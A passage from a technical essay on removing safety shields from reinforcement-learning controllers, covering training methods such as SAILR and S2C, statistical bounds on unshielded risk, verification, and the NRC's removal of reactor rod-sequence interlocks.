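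The shield can be switched on with probability *p* either at each step or for a whole episode. If the choice is made at each step, a 100-step episode runs entirely unshielded only 0.6% of the time at *p* = 0.05 (0.95¹⁰⁰) and 37% of the time at *p* = 0.01. The controller would then get nearly all its practice at long unshielded runs at the end, so training should continue for some time after *p* reaches zero. Choosing once per episode avoids this problem, because half the episodes are already unshielded at *p* = 0.5, but it also exposes the controller to more violations earlier. Both versions work by letting violations happen, so fade-out should be done in a simulator.

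Carr and colleagues' plots of reward under fade-out come from controllers that received the list of possible positions as an input. The shield also relies on the component that produces this list. An engineer who physically removed the shield would have to keep that component, because the controller cannot run without it.

### SAILR: making interventions the end of the episode

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) wanted a guarantee that covers the controller after the shield is removed. Their method, SAILR, changes both the rule for intervening and the problem the controller learns to solve.

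The rule takes the estimated risk of ending in an unsafe state if the machine takes the proposed action and then hands over to a backup controller, and subtracts the risk if the backup takes over immediately. The difference is the *advantage*, and the shield intervenes when it exceeds a threshold η (eta). Suppose the risk of a crash is 1% if the backup takes over now, 2.5% if it takes over after half thrust, and 6% if it takes over after full thrust. The advantages are 1.5 and 5 percentage points, so with η at 2 points the shield allows half thrust and blocks full thrust.

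A simpler rule would block any action whose own risk is above a threshold. If the craft will crash even under the backup, this rule blocks every action, although blocking no longer helps. SAILR's shield stops intervening in that case, because the advantage of every action is zero or negative.

The second change is to the *decision process*, the set of states, actions and rewards that defines the learning problem. When the shield intervenes, the backup steers the real machine to safety, but the training data omit this. Instead, they record the controller's proposed action, a reward of −1 and a move to a dead-end state with no further reward. The controller therefore never trains on an example in which full thrust leads to a successful docking. In SAILR, an unsafe state has a reward of zero, so the controller receives a lower reward for an intervention than for a crash.

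Training then repeats four steps. The learning algorithm supplies a controller, the controller collects experience with the shield on, the program rewrites that experience as described, and the algorithm learns from the rewritten experience. Any standard learning algorithm works because the rewritten problem has no separate safety constraint.

Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the controller's risk once the intervention rule is gone:

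risk ≤ *Q*₀ + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε

*Q*₀ is the estimated risk of the backup controller from the starting states. The learned controller inherits this risk, so a poor backup gives a weak guarantee, but the backup only has to be safe from those starting states. η is the threshold, the extra risk the shield allows in a single action. σ (sigma) measures how much the risk estimates may understate the risk at each step. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below one that makes later events count for less, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the tolerated risk over the effective length of the task. ε (epsilon) is how far the learned controller falls short of the best possible total reward in the rewritten problem. The 2γ is a ceiling that matters only when the bound is already too loose to be useful.

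ε appears in a bound on safety because, as in the on/off test, removing the shield can only add failures in runs where it would have intervened. Each intervention lowers the controller's score by at least one point compared with picking an allowed action, so a controller within ε of the best score cannot trigger many of them. The same reasoning gives a quick check that does not require knowing ε. If a craft with a post-shield never crashes, the controller without the shield would crash in no more runs than the shield intervenes in, and the true number may be much lower.

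The argument holds only if every state has at least one allowed action. SAILR's rule ensures this when the backup uses the same actions as the controller. The condition may fail if the backup can do something the controller cannot, such as trigger a kill switch or fire an emergency thruster. The controller could then reach states where all of its actions trigger the shield, and its best strategy might be to collect reward on the way there and accept the −1 penalty.

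The bound is useful only when its terms are very small. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies by 100, so a threshold of 1% makes the bound at least 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep that term to 1%, σ and η together must be no more than 0.0001. In a task that gives up to one point per step, the total reward can reach 100, and a controller 1% short of the best score would again have a bound of at least 100%. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 reduces the last term to ε/10, though the problem may then be harder to learn.

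The bound also discounts late failures, so the "risk" it limits is lower than the actual chance of a crash. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 230, about the length of an average trial in one of the docking experiments, counts as only a tenth of a crash. A 1% bound would therefore allow crashes at that step in about 10% of trials. Raising γ to 0.999 mostly fixes this but increases the multiplier to 1,000. In practice, ε is also unknown, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible score. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding what makes a controller safe to unshield, but it is unlikely to prove that a particular controller is safe.

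Wagener and colleagues also tested SAILR on simulated robotics tasks, using PPO as the learning algorithm. They report that training with SAILR produced only a small fraction as many unsafe runs as standard safe-learning methods, and that the final controllers performed well and safely without intervention.

A second bound limits the learned controller's performance shortfall against any other controller to 2*P*/(1 − γ) + ε, where *P* is the discounted probability that the other controller would have triggered the shield. If the shield blocks the best way of doing the task, SAILR's controller never learns it, even if the shield is removed afterwards. Fade-out is better suited to that case because the controller keeps learning as the restriction lifts.

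### Building the shield's rule into the controller

In more recent methods, the shield blocks or penalises the controller's proposed action and also gives the controller an acceptable one to learn from.

Yang and colleagues' CBF-RL is named after *control barrier functions*. A barrier function *h* measures the margin of safety and is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter lets the margin shrink only by a set fraction per step, so the machine approaches the edge more slowly as it gets closer. In the docking task, *h* could be the speed limit minus the current speed. At 100 metres and 0.38 m/s, the margin is about 0.025 m/s. If the margin is allowed to halve each second, the filter cuts a one-newton command to about 0.14 newtons, compared with 0.3 newtons for a filter that only checks the speed limit.

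During training, the filter corrects each proposed action before the simulator executes it, and an extra reward term favours proposals that already satisfy the barrier rule. Yang and colleagues argue that with the filter alone, the controller may not learn the rule, and that the reward term alone does not prevent unsafe actions during training. They also compute the corrected action with a formula, whereas many filters solve an optimisation problem at every step. This difference matters when a simulator runs thousands of robots at once.

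Their theorem covers less than the method's purpose might suggest. It takes a controller that satisfies the barrier rule in every state and shows that its margin stays above

(1 − αΔ*t*)^*k* · *h*₀ − μ/(αΔ*t*)

after *k* steps. Here *h*₀ is the starting margin, Δ*t* is the length of a simulator step and α sets how fast the margin may shrink. The last term is the error from applying a continuous-time rule in discrete steps, and it vanishes as the steps get shorter. The filter satisfies the rule by construction, so the theorem justifies using this filter in a simulator. The learned network satisfies it only if training succeeded, which the theorem does not address.

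The evidence for removal is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran it on the real robot with no filter. The robot climbed stairs and avoided obstacles under commands that would make conventionally trained controllers fail. They left the filter out because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and its noisy sensors give it a poor estimate of its own state. During training, they varied the simulated conditions widely. This shows that a complex machine can work without its filter, but a handful of successful climbs provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand.

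Cao and Borrelli report better numbers for *imitation learning*, where the controller copies an expert's actions instead of learning from rewards. Their training alternates between one step towards the expert's action and a block of steps towards the nearest action the safety filter would accept. This avoids combining the two aims in the kind of weighted sum that caused the thrust problem above.

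In the thrust example, suppose the controller proposes 0.3 newtons, which is the limit, and the expert uses 1. An imitation step moves the proposal a tenth of the way to the expert's value, to 0.37. If each safety step then halves the excess over the limit, the proposal falls to 0.335, then 0.318, and is within 0.0003 of the limit after eight steps. Increasing the number of safety steps in proportion to the logarithm of the training time elapsed drives the remaining excess towards zero. Cao and Borrelli call this method interleaved projected gradient descent. In mathematics, "projection" means moving to the nearest permitted point.

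The experiment used a simulated race car. The expert was a planning algorithm that drove fast and often broke the rules by leaving the permitted part of the track or turning too far from the track's direction. Each controller drove from 120 starting positions per random seed.

| Driver | Filter while driving | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | No | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
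| Expert | Yes | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Plain imitation | No | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | No | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus penalty, best weight | No | 21 of 360 (6%) | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved training | No | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

The network trained to copy a perfectly safe driver was not safe itself. It made small errors, and its training treated errors towards the edge of the track as no worse than errors towards the middle. The penalty method was also hard to tune. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and increased violations from 6% to 21%. Interleaved training only needed a large enough weight, with violations around 13% at weights of 1 or below and around 1% at 10 and 100. At a weight of 10, four of the six interleaved controllers had no violations, and the other two had five and two.

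With a single safety step, 12% of episodes had a violation. A full block of safety steps toward a fixed target reduced this to 6%, and recalculating the target (the nearest safe action) before each step reduced it to 1%.

Cao and Borrelli prove that this kind of training makes the controller's actions safe in the states it trained on if each safety step moves the actions mostly in the intended direction. They also show that the racing controllers did not meet this condition. The filter would have corrected the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps, but the network uses the same weights for all states, so correcting those few also changed the actions in all the others. Between 88% and 95% of the squared change in actions occurred in states that needed no correction. A safety shield on a competent controller will usually intervene rarely too, so operators should expect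 that their controllers won't meet the theorem's condition either.

The improvement in racing had a different cause. The controllers trained in rounds, with the expert labelling the states they reached while driving, and safety steps early in training changed which states they reached. When Cao and Borrelli trained new controllers by plain imitation on the data from an interleaved run, 13 of 360 episodes had violations, compared with 110 on the data from a plain run. The benefit may therefore disappear if a developer applies the method to a fixed set of old recordings. Cao and Borrelli call a runtime filter "a sensible fallback", since their guarantees cover only the training states.

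### The case for a permanent filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reject the aim of working without a shield. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, they argue that a controller should train with a safety filter and keep the same one in deployment. They object to making one network responsible for both safety and the task because the balance is hard to tune and the controller tends to be too timid or too reckless, either of which an opponent can exploit.

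S2C has two stages. The first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that acts to make the robot fail. The second places the filter inside the simulator and trains the task controller there, with no penalty when the filter intervenes. The filter's corrections are then part of the controller's training environment, and the controller learns tactics that work with them.

Wu and colleagues support this with a theorem about *perfect* filters, which block every unsafe action and never alter a safe one. If neither of two players can do better in the filtered game by changing strategy alone, the theorem shows that the same is true of their resulting behaviour in the original game, as long as both players use only safe strategies. If another safe strategy did better in the original game, it would also have done better in the filtered game, because a perfect filter would have left it unchanged.

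S2C was tested in a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90%. The rival controllers had learned without a filter, through penalties, limits on violations or training episodes that ended at the first violation. The best of them won 56%.

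Wu and colleagues also tested the rivals with the same filter added only at deployment, which is the most useful comparison for a removal decision. In the symmetric game, the filter made them safer by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, it cut the win rate of the controller trained with early-ending episodes from 68% to 46% without improving its safety. Wu and colleagues explain that such controllers keep proposing actions the filter has to override. Adding a shield that a controller did not train with can therefore hurt its performance, as removing one can.

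S2C's filter is imperfect. With the filter on, violations still occurred in about 10% of simulated games in the symmetric version and 12% in the other, and in two of ten attacking rounds and one of ten defending rounds against a human on a real field. The perfect-filter theorem does not cover imperfect filters, and Wu and colleagues leave that case open. They also do not report how S2C's controller behaves without the filter. Since nothing in the controller's training discouraged interventions, an operator should assume that it depends on the filter until a test shows otherwise.

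### What each side assumes

Both sides agree that a controller should finish its training under the conditions it will work in. Wu and colleagues meet this requirement by never removing the filter, and fade-out meets it by ending training with the shield fully off. Suddenly switching off the shield after training violates the requirement, as does adding a new filter to a trained controller.

The papers differ in what they assume the deployed machine can support. Permanent filtering assumes that the machine can run the filter and has reliable enough sensing. In Wu and colleagues' hardware tests, a small onboard computer ran the controller and filter 50 times a second, but a tracking system with base stations at the corners of the field supplied both players' positions. Yang and colleagues' humanoid had to work without such external tracking outside the laboratory. Wagener and colleagues similarly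 consider shields that need resources available only in training, such as heavy planning computations. If the deployed machine cannot run the filter, the controller must work without it, whether or not it was trained to do so.

Training a controller to work without its shield assumes that it will meet conditions like those in training and that someone can tolerate the remaining failures. The first assumption is weakest against an opponent, who will look for states that training missed. The second matters because even the best measured results for this approach include a violation in about 1% of racing episodes and between 0.1% and 0.5% of grid-task episodes. In both experiments, the version with a working shield had no violations.

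An operator whose machine can run the shield can train the controller to work without it and still leave it on. Penalties, SAILR or interleaved training can produce a controller that seldom needs correcting, and the shield can correct the unsafe actions that remain. This avoids the clash that Wu and colleagues observed, which arose because the controllers kept proposing unsafe actions. It also leaves the option of removing the shield later. A controller trained under a permanent filter with no penalty would first need further training, for example with fade-out, and then a new on/off test.

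## Estimating the risk of running without the shield

Records of shielded operation show how often a controller makes a first mistake, which puts an upper limit on the risk of running it without the shield. An operator can calculate this limit before removing the shield, even though the records cannot show what the controller would do after its first uncorrected mistake.

### The same-random-draws bound

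Suppose the docking craft flies the same episode with and without a post-shield, using the same random draws, as in the on/off test. The two flights are identical until the shield first intervenes, or to the end if it never does.

An unshielded flight can therefore break a safety rule in only two cases: the shielded flight broke it too, or the shield intervened at some point. In terms of probabilities,

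P(violation without shield) ≤ P(violation with shield) + P(at least one intervention)

Wagener and colleagues prove this inequality for episodes of any length, as a step towards SAILR's guarantee. If the shield is *sound*, meaning it prevents every violation, the first term on the right is zero. The chance of a violation without the shield is then at most the chance of an intervention with it. Both terms on the right come from shielded operation, so the bound can be estimated without running the controller unshielded.

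The operator should count episodes with at least one intervention, because a rate per decision can be misleading. Haroon and colleagues' cart-pole shield intervened on 0.04% of decisions. If an episode lasts 230 decisions, the shield could have intervened in about 9% of episodes, if each intervention fell in a different episode, or in only 0.04%, if it intervened on every decision in a few episodes.

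A controller can have no violations under the shield and still be unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues trained controllers for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that must keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. One of their shields allowed no violations during training, but the controllers trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think this shield blocked every available action in some states, so the controller could not learn to avoid interventions. The inequality implies that a controller that is often unsafe alone must trigger a sound shield at least as often, so counting interventions, unlike counting violations, should have given a warning.

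### Turning counts into limits

Suppose a log covers 10,000 independent episodes and contains no interventions. If the true chance of an intervention is *p* per episode, the chance of such a log is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is about 3 in 10,000. A controller with a higher rate would produce a log with no interventions less than 5% of the time. For *n* episodes without an intervention, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so an operator needs about three million of them to show a risk below one in a million.

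If 12 of the 10,000 episodes contain an intervention, the observed rate is 1.2 in 1,000 and the upper limit is about 1.9 in 1,000. If the shield is sound, these figures are also limits on the chance of a violation without it.

The calculation assumes independent episodes. If a tester runs 100 starting states 100 times each in a simulator with no other randomness, the log has 10,000 entries but only 100 different episodes, so the limit is 3%.

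Picking the best of several controllers also invalidates the calculation. Suppose a developer trains ten controllers, each of which would trigger the shield in 3 of every 1,000 episodes, and tests each one for 1,000 episodes. Each controller has a 5% chance of finishing its test without triggering the shield, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. A developer who picks that controller and quotes the usual limit is claiming too much. Testing the chosen controller again on a fresh set of episodes fixes the problem.

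### Masks leave nothing to count

Because a mask acts before the controller chooses, its log contains no interventions. The operator can instead record *q*, the total probability that the controller gave to forbidden actions at each step before the mask removed them. The chance that the unmasked controller would choose at least one forbidden action in an episode of *T* steps is exactly

1 − average of [(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*_T)]

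where the average runs over masked episodes. The formula works because masking divides the probability of each allowed action by 1 − *q*, and multiplying by 1 − *q* at every step undoes this.

An untrained controller with four actions, one of them forbidden, has a *q* of 25%. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one forbidden choice is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Even with a *q* of 1%, the chance over 230 steps is 90%. Keeping it below 1 in 1,000 over 230 steps would require an average *q* of about 4 in a million.

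Averaging *q* across episodes before applying the formula can overstate the risk. Suppose *q* is zero throughout half of the episodes and 50% at every step in the other half. The average is again 25%, which would give a 94% risk of a forbidden choice over ten steps, but only about half of the episodes would include one.

Because the log holds probabilities instead of yes-or-no events, the operator can use it to estimate a risk of one in a million without running a million episodes. The estimate applies only to the kinds of episode in the log. Even if *q* is tiny in ten thousand logged episodes, the controller could still give a forbidden action high probability in 3 of every 10,000 episodes. If the deployed controller will always take its top-scoring action, the operator should record whether that action was forbidden and count episodes as for a post-shield.

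### Tightening a loose bound

Many interventions prevent nothing. If a cautious shield steps in during 40% of docking episodes, the bound on the unshielded risk is 40%, although perhaps only one episode in a thousand would have ended in a crash. With a sound shield, the exact relation is

P(violation without shield) = P(at least one intervention) × P(violation without shield, given that one occurred)

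The bound sets the last factor to one. A tester can estimate that factor by resuming the simulation from the moment of the first intervention in each affected episode, with the shield switched off. If 3 of the 12 episodes above then end in a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate falls from 19 to 7.8 in 10,000.

On a real machine, assessors cannot replay an intervention to see what would have happened without it. They have to reconstruct that from the data recorded just before the intervention. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake. They cite work on public-road data that also models how other drivers might have responded, and they warn that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not settle the question.

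The same paper shows why the log should distinguish between types of shield error. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, a monitor makes two unnecessary interventions and misses two necessary ones. An unnecessary intervention only loosens the bound, but missing a necessary one means the shield is not sound. Recording them all as "four errors" hides this difference, and Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse data can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

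In simulation, the tester can also get a tighter bound by rerunning the episodes with a less restrictive shield, as long as it is still sound. Wagener and colleagues prove that, among the safest rules of their kind, the one that gives a controller the most freedom before the first intervention is based on the lowest risk still achievable after each action. This rule is usually too hard to compute exactly, but any shield closer to it than the original removes some unnecessary interventions from the count.

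### When the bound fails

If the shield is unsound, an unshielded craft can crash in an episode with no interventions. This is possible here because the docking shield's speed limit doesn't match the crash rule. Counting every episode that has an intervention *or* a violation solves the problem, since the 3-in-10,000 limit then holds for a log with neither, whether or not the shield is sound. Something other than the shield's own sensors should detect the violations, because a faulty range finder could hide both a violation and the need to intervene.

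A shield calculated from a model can fail if the model is wrong. Carr and colleagues prove that if a shield only has to keep the machine out of bad states, its model must contain every transition the real machine can make. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, but it doesn't need their probabilities.

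Some shields are built in ways that don't guarantee this. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) divided the states into small cells, ran simulations from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and noted which cells they reached. With too few points, this method can miss a reachable cell. In one task, a controller had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. With the larger of two cell sizes and two sample points per dimension, the researchers found an unsafe run despite the shield, but they found none in a million episodes with four or more points per dimension.

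If a million episodes pass without a safety violation, the chance of a violation in any one episode is at most 4.6 in a million at 99% confidence, so the system is at least 99.9995% safe. Brorholt and colleagues report that figure for three other systems, but for the ball they report 99.9999%, which would take several million episodes without a violation. They made the controller act at random in these runs because a trained one might not test the shield enough. The results are evidence about the shield, but a trained controller could still steer the machine towards a gap in it that random actions seldom reach.

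The bound also fails if the controller receives the mask, or a flag for past interventions, as an input. Removing the shield may then change that input from the first step, so the paired flights may no longer be identical even where the shield would never have acted. The tester can restore the bound by setting the input to the value it will have after removal, then collecting a new log with the shield still on. If disconnecting the shield frees the processor and commands reach the thrusters sooner, the new log should also use the new timing.

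The bound also does not carry over to different conditions. The cart-pole shield intervened far more often after the mass changed, so a bound calculated from the first log would have been far too low. The operator needs a new log after every retraining as well.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The 3/*n* rule is impractical at the reliability standards for life-critical equipment. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

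One way around this is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining faults would take longer to appear, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

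An operator might also multiply the controller's failure rate by the rate at which a separate monitor misses failures, but this understates the risk if the two tend to fail on the same inputs. For example, if the controller fails once in 10,000 episodes and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000, multiplying implies that both fail together only once in 100 million episodes. Butler and Finelli examine the same argument for three separately written programs that vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour at one execution per second is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. A controller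 and a monitor that learned from the same data may well fail on the same inputs too.

Butler and Finelli also doubted that testers could speed up the process much, because real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have and somebody must check every output. Modern simulators weaken this objection. A thousand simulated craft running a thousand times faster than real time would complete 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. But those hours are evidence about the simulated craft, and no practical amount of testing could show that the simulator includes every kind of event that happens once in 10¹⁰ hours on the real craft.

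This conclusion is widely shared. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the limits of what assessors can establish for software that needs ultra-high dependability. It adds that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

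### What past safe operation adds

Later researchers asked how much a clean record is worth when it comes on top of other evidence. Suppose that careful design and analysis make an assessor 90% confident, before any testing, that the controller has no dangerous faults. Call this prior confidence θ. If the controller does have a fault, it fails in each episode with some unknown chance *f*. After *r* clean episodes, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is

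[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *f*)^(*r*+*n*)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *f*)^*r*]

Nobody knows *f*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The table compares this approach with the case where the assessor has no prior knowledge and treats every failure rate as equally likely.

| Further episodes | Chance that all are clean, no prior knowledge | Chance that all are clean, 90% prior confidence |
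|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the clean record | 91% | at least 99.6% |
| As many as the clean record | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| Ten times the clean record | 9% | at least 92.7% |

Without prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 episodes is about even after 10,000 episodes without one. If the assessor was already 90% confident that the controller would never fail, the chance of it continuing to operate without a failure is at least 90% over any period. That chance is much higher over short periods, which is an argument for extending operation gradually.

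*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this to aircraft. Flight tests before certification might cover a thousand flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. The tests cannot justify confidence in all of those flights, but they may justify confidence in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those six months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that applies the same idea to autonomous vehicles.

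The estimate depends mostly on the prior confidence, which is hard to justify for a neural network. A controller that samples its actions from softmax probabilities gives every action a nonzero chance, so an assessor cannot claim that its chance of choosing a forbidden action is zero. The assessor could more realistically claim that the chance is below some small value, but would need evidence other than the same test record.

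A record from one setting is weaker evidence in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for autonomous vehicles in which 9% of scenarios are adverse in the new setting, against 14% in the old one. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, conservative confidence is 84.4% with no record from the old setting and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from it. Confidence levels off as the old record grows further, because that record counts only through an assumption about how the two settings compare, which more driving in the old setting does not test.

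Removing a shield also changes the conditions in which the controller runs. Given the same random draws, shielded and unshielded runs are identical until the shield first intervenes, so the shielded record applies up to that point. After that, an assessor can estimate the risk only from replays and assumptions.

### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary simulation is inefficient because most episodes are uneventful. Suppose a severe thruster disturbance occurs in one docking episode in 10,000, and the unshielded craft crashes in a fifth of those episodes and almost never otherwise. Its crash rate is then 2 in 100,000, so a tester would need about five million episodes to see 100 crashes.

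With *importance sampling*, the tester includes the disturbance more often than it occurs in reality, then weights the results to correct for this. If the disturbance is included in half of 1,000 episodes, about 100 of them will end in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of 0.0002, which is the disturbance's real probability (0.0001) divided by its probability in the test (0.5). The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000, but it takes 1,000 episodes instead of five million.

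The saving depends on the tester knowing which conditions are dangerous. A single crash in an episode without the disturbance would count as about two crashes and raise the estimate to around 2 in 1,000. If such crashes occur once in 10,000 episodes, most tests of this size will miss them and give an estimate several times too low. The correction also depends on knowing how common the disturbance is. If it occurs ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true risk is ten times the estimate.

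The *cross-entropy method* helps to find dangerous conditions. The tester runs a batch of simulations, picks those that came closest to a crash, shifts the next batch towards similar conditions and repeats, keeping track of the correction each time. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used both techniques to test autonomous vehicles, but that such approaches typically need validated simulation models or other detailed inputs.

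Testers can also use the shield to estimate the risk. If the shield is sound, every unshielded crash must pass through a state where the shield would have intervened. The tester can save the state at each episode's first intervention and run many unshielded continuations from it with new random draws. If 12 of 10,000 episodes reach such a state and 2% of the continuations crash, the estimated risk is 0.0012 × 0.02, or 2.4 crashes per 100,000 episodes. But 12 saved states are a small sample, and running more continuations from them does not make up for intervention states the tester never found.

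A tester can also use an optimisation program to look for the disturbance most likely to cause a crash. A crash found this way shows that the controller can fail, but not how often it will. Finding no crash is much weaker evidence that the controller is safe, especially if someone planted a trigger during training that the search never tries.

### Proving that the controller is safe

A proof can cover infinitely many states, including ones that no test would reach. The most convenient property to prove is that the shield would never intervene, meaning that in every state of the safe set the controller proposes an action the shield would allow. Each allowed action keeps the machine inside the safe set, so a controller with this property never leaves it, and the proof needs to examine only one decision at a time. This method suits controllers that always take their top-scoring action or compute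 a single command, but it can't be used with softmax sampling, which gives every forbidden action some probability.

Verification tools work with sets of states. For the docking craft, a tool might take all distances from 99 to 101 metres and all speeds from 0.36 to 0.38 m/s, then calculate a range guaranteed to contain the network's command for every combination. If every command in that range is allowed, the tool has proved that set safe and moves to the next.

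The calculated range is usually too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, a simple tool that treats each term separately puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although it is always zero. Thousands of such overestimates in a network can produce a range that includes forbidden commands the controller would never give. The tool can split the set into smaller ones and repeat the calculation on each, but the number of sets grows quickly.

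Exact methods avoid the overestimates by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so each unit has two cases. A network with 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Most may be impossible or irrelevant, and a good tool rules them out in large groups, but the worst case limits the size of network it can handle reliably.

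Proofs about the machine's motion also take a long time to compute. Brorholt and colleagues compared their sampled shield for the bouncing ball with one they built using a reachability tool, which calculates ranges guaranteed to contain every possible next state. The sampled shield took 19 minutes to build, and the proven one took 41 hours. With a coarser time step, the tool ran for more than 24 hours and then classified the starting state as unsafe because its ranges were too wide.

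That problem had no neural network and only two state variables, height and speed, divided into 3.6 million cells. The docking craft has six state variables. Dividing each into only 100 intervals gives a trillion cells, which would take about 1,300 years at the same rate. These timings are from 2023, for a uniform grid on a desktop computer, so they don't show what the best tools can do in 2026. A tool that splits the space only where necessary would be much faster, but each added state variable would still multiply the work.

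Carr and colleagues suggest that removing a shield may make the network easier to verify, because the analysis no longer has to include the shield or the component that tracks possible states. This does not apply if the controller reads that component's output, because the proof then has to cover both the controller and the component.

A safety proof applies only to particular weights, a particular set of states and a mathematical model of the machine. It no longer holds if the controller is retrained or meets a disturbance larger than the model allows. Engineers usually allow for differences between model and machine by proving safety for a range of masses, thrusts and sensor errors. A wider range makes the proof more credible but harder to complete, and the controller may not be safe across the whole range.

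An operator can check the chosen range during shielded operation by comparing each predicted state with the actual one. If the error ever exceeds what the proof allows, the proof does not apply to that machine. If the error stays within that allowance for 10,000 independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on the chance that an episode breaks the assumption is again 3 in 10,000. The proof establishes what the controller does inside the model, but confidence that the model fits the machine still depends on testing.

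## How industrial plants have removed interlocks

An interlock prevents an action unless set conditions hold, so it does much the same job for a plant as an action shield does for a controller. American nuclear power stations removed two kinds of interlock in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the regulator's files show why it agreed.

### The rod sequence control system

Operators of a boiling water reactor control the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. They start the reactor by withdrawing the rods in a prescribed order, which matters because of a rare event called a rod drop. If a rod comes loose from its drive and sticks in the core, the drive can move down without it, and the rod may later fall suddenly, causing a power surge around the gap. The size of the surge depends on the rod's *worth*, meaning how strongly it was holding back the reaction. A rod's worth depends on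 where the other rods are, so withdrawing rods in the wrong order can give one of them an unusually high worth.

The rod sequence control system blocked operators from selecting, withdrawing or inserting a rod out of order, so it resembled an action mask. It was hard-wired and active only at low power, generally below 20% of full power. It could not stop a rod from dropping, but it kept the rods in patterns that would limit the damage if one dropped. Every reactor that had it also had a rod worth minimizer, a computer-controlled system with a similar function.

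In August 1986 a group of reactor owners asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let them drop the rod sequence control system and keep the rod worth minimizer as a backup to the operator. They also asked for permission to have the minimizer off above 10% power instead of 20%. The NRC agreed, and its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* gives the reasons.

NRC staff first reviewed why the system had been required around 1973. Calculations at the time suggested that even a minor error in the rod pattern could let a dropped rod heat the fuel beyond the accepted limit. Plants maintained the minimizer poorly and often bypassed it, having a second operator check the rods instead. Regulators also distrusted computers as protection, and nobody had a trusted estimate of how likely the accident was. The staff then asked whether each concern still held.

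The probability estimate came from a 1975 study by NRC staff. For a dropped rod to exceed the fuel limit, 13 things must all happen. The rod must come loose and stick in the top sixth of the core, with nobody noticing either fault, and the drive must then move down at least two or three feet. Operators must also have withdrawn rods in the wrong order without noticing, and in a way that gave the stuck rod an unusually high worth. Finally, the rod must fall while the reactor is below 10% power and in a small part of the startup sequence. The staff put the combined probability at about one in a trillion per reactor-year, assuming that neither the rod sequence control system nor the minimizer was in use.

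That figure is a product of many small probabilities, so it is open to Butler and Finelli's objection that failures may not be independent. A badly run startup, for example, could produce both the wrong rod pattern and the failure to notice it. The staff answered that the margin was large enough to allow for such interactions. They also pointed out that reactors had since run for about ten times as many years as the study had covered, without a rod drop or even two of the necessary initiating events occurring together. This record supports the estimates for individual faults, but it cannot confirm the overall figure, because even 1,000 reactor-years without an accident would only show that the risk is below about 3 in 1,000 per year.

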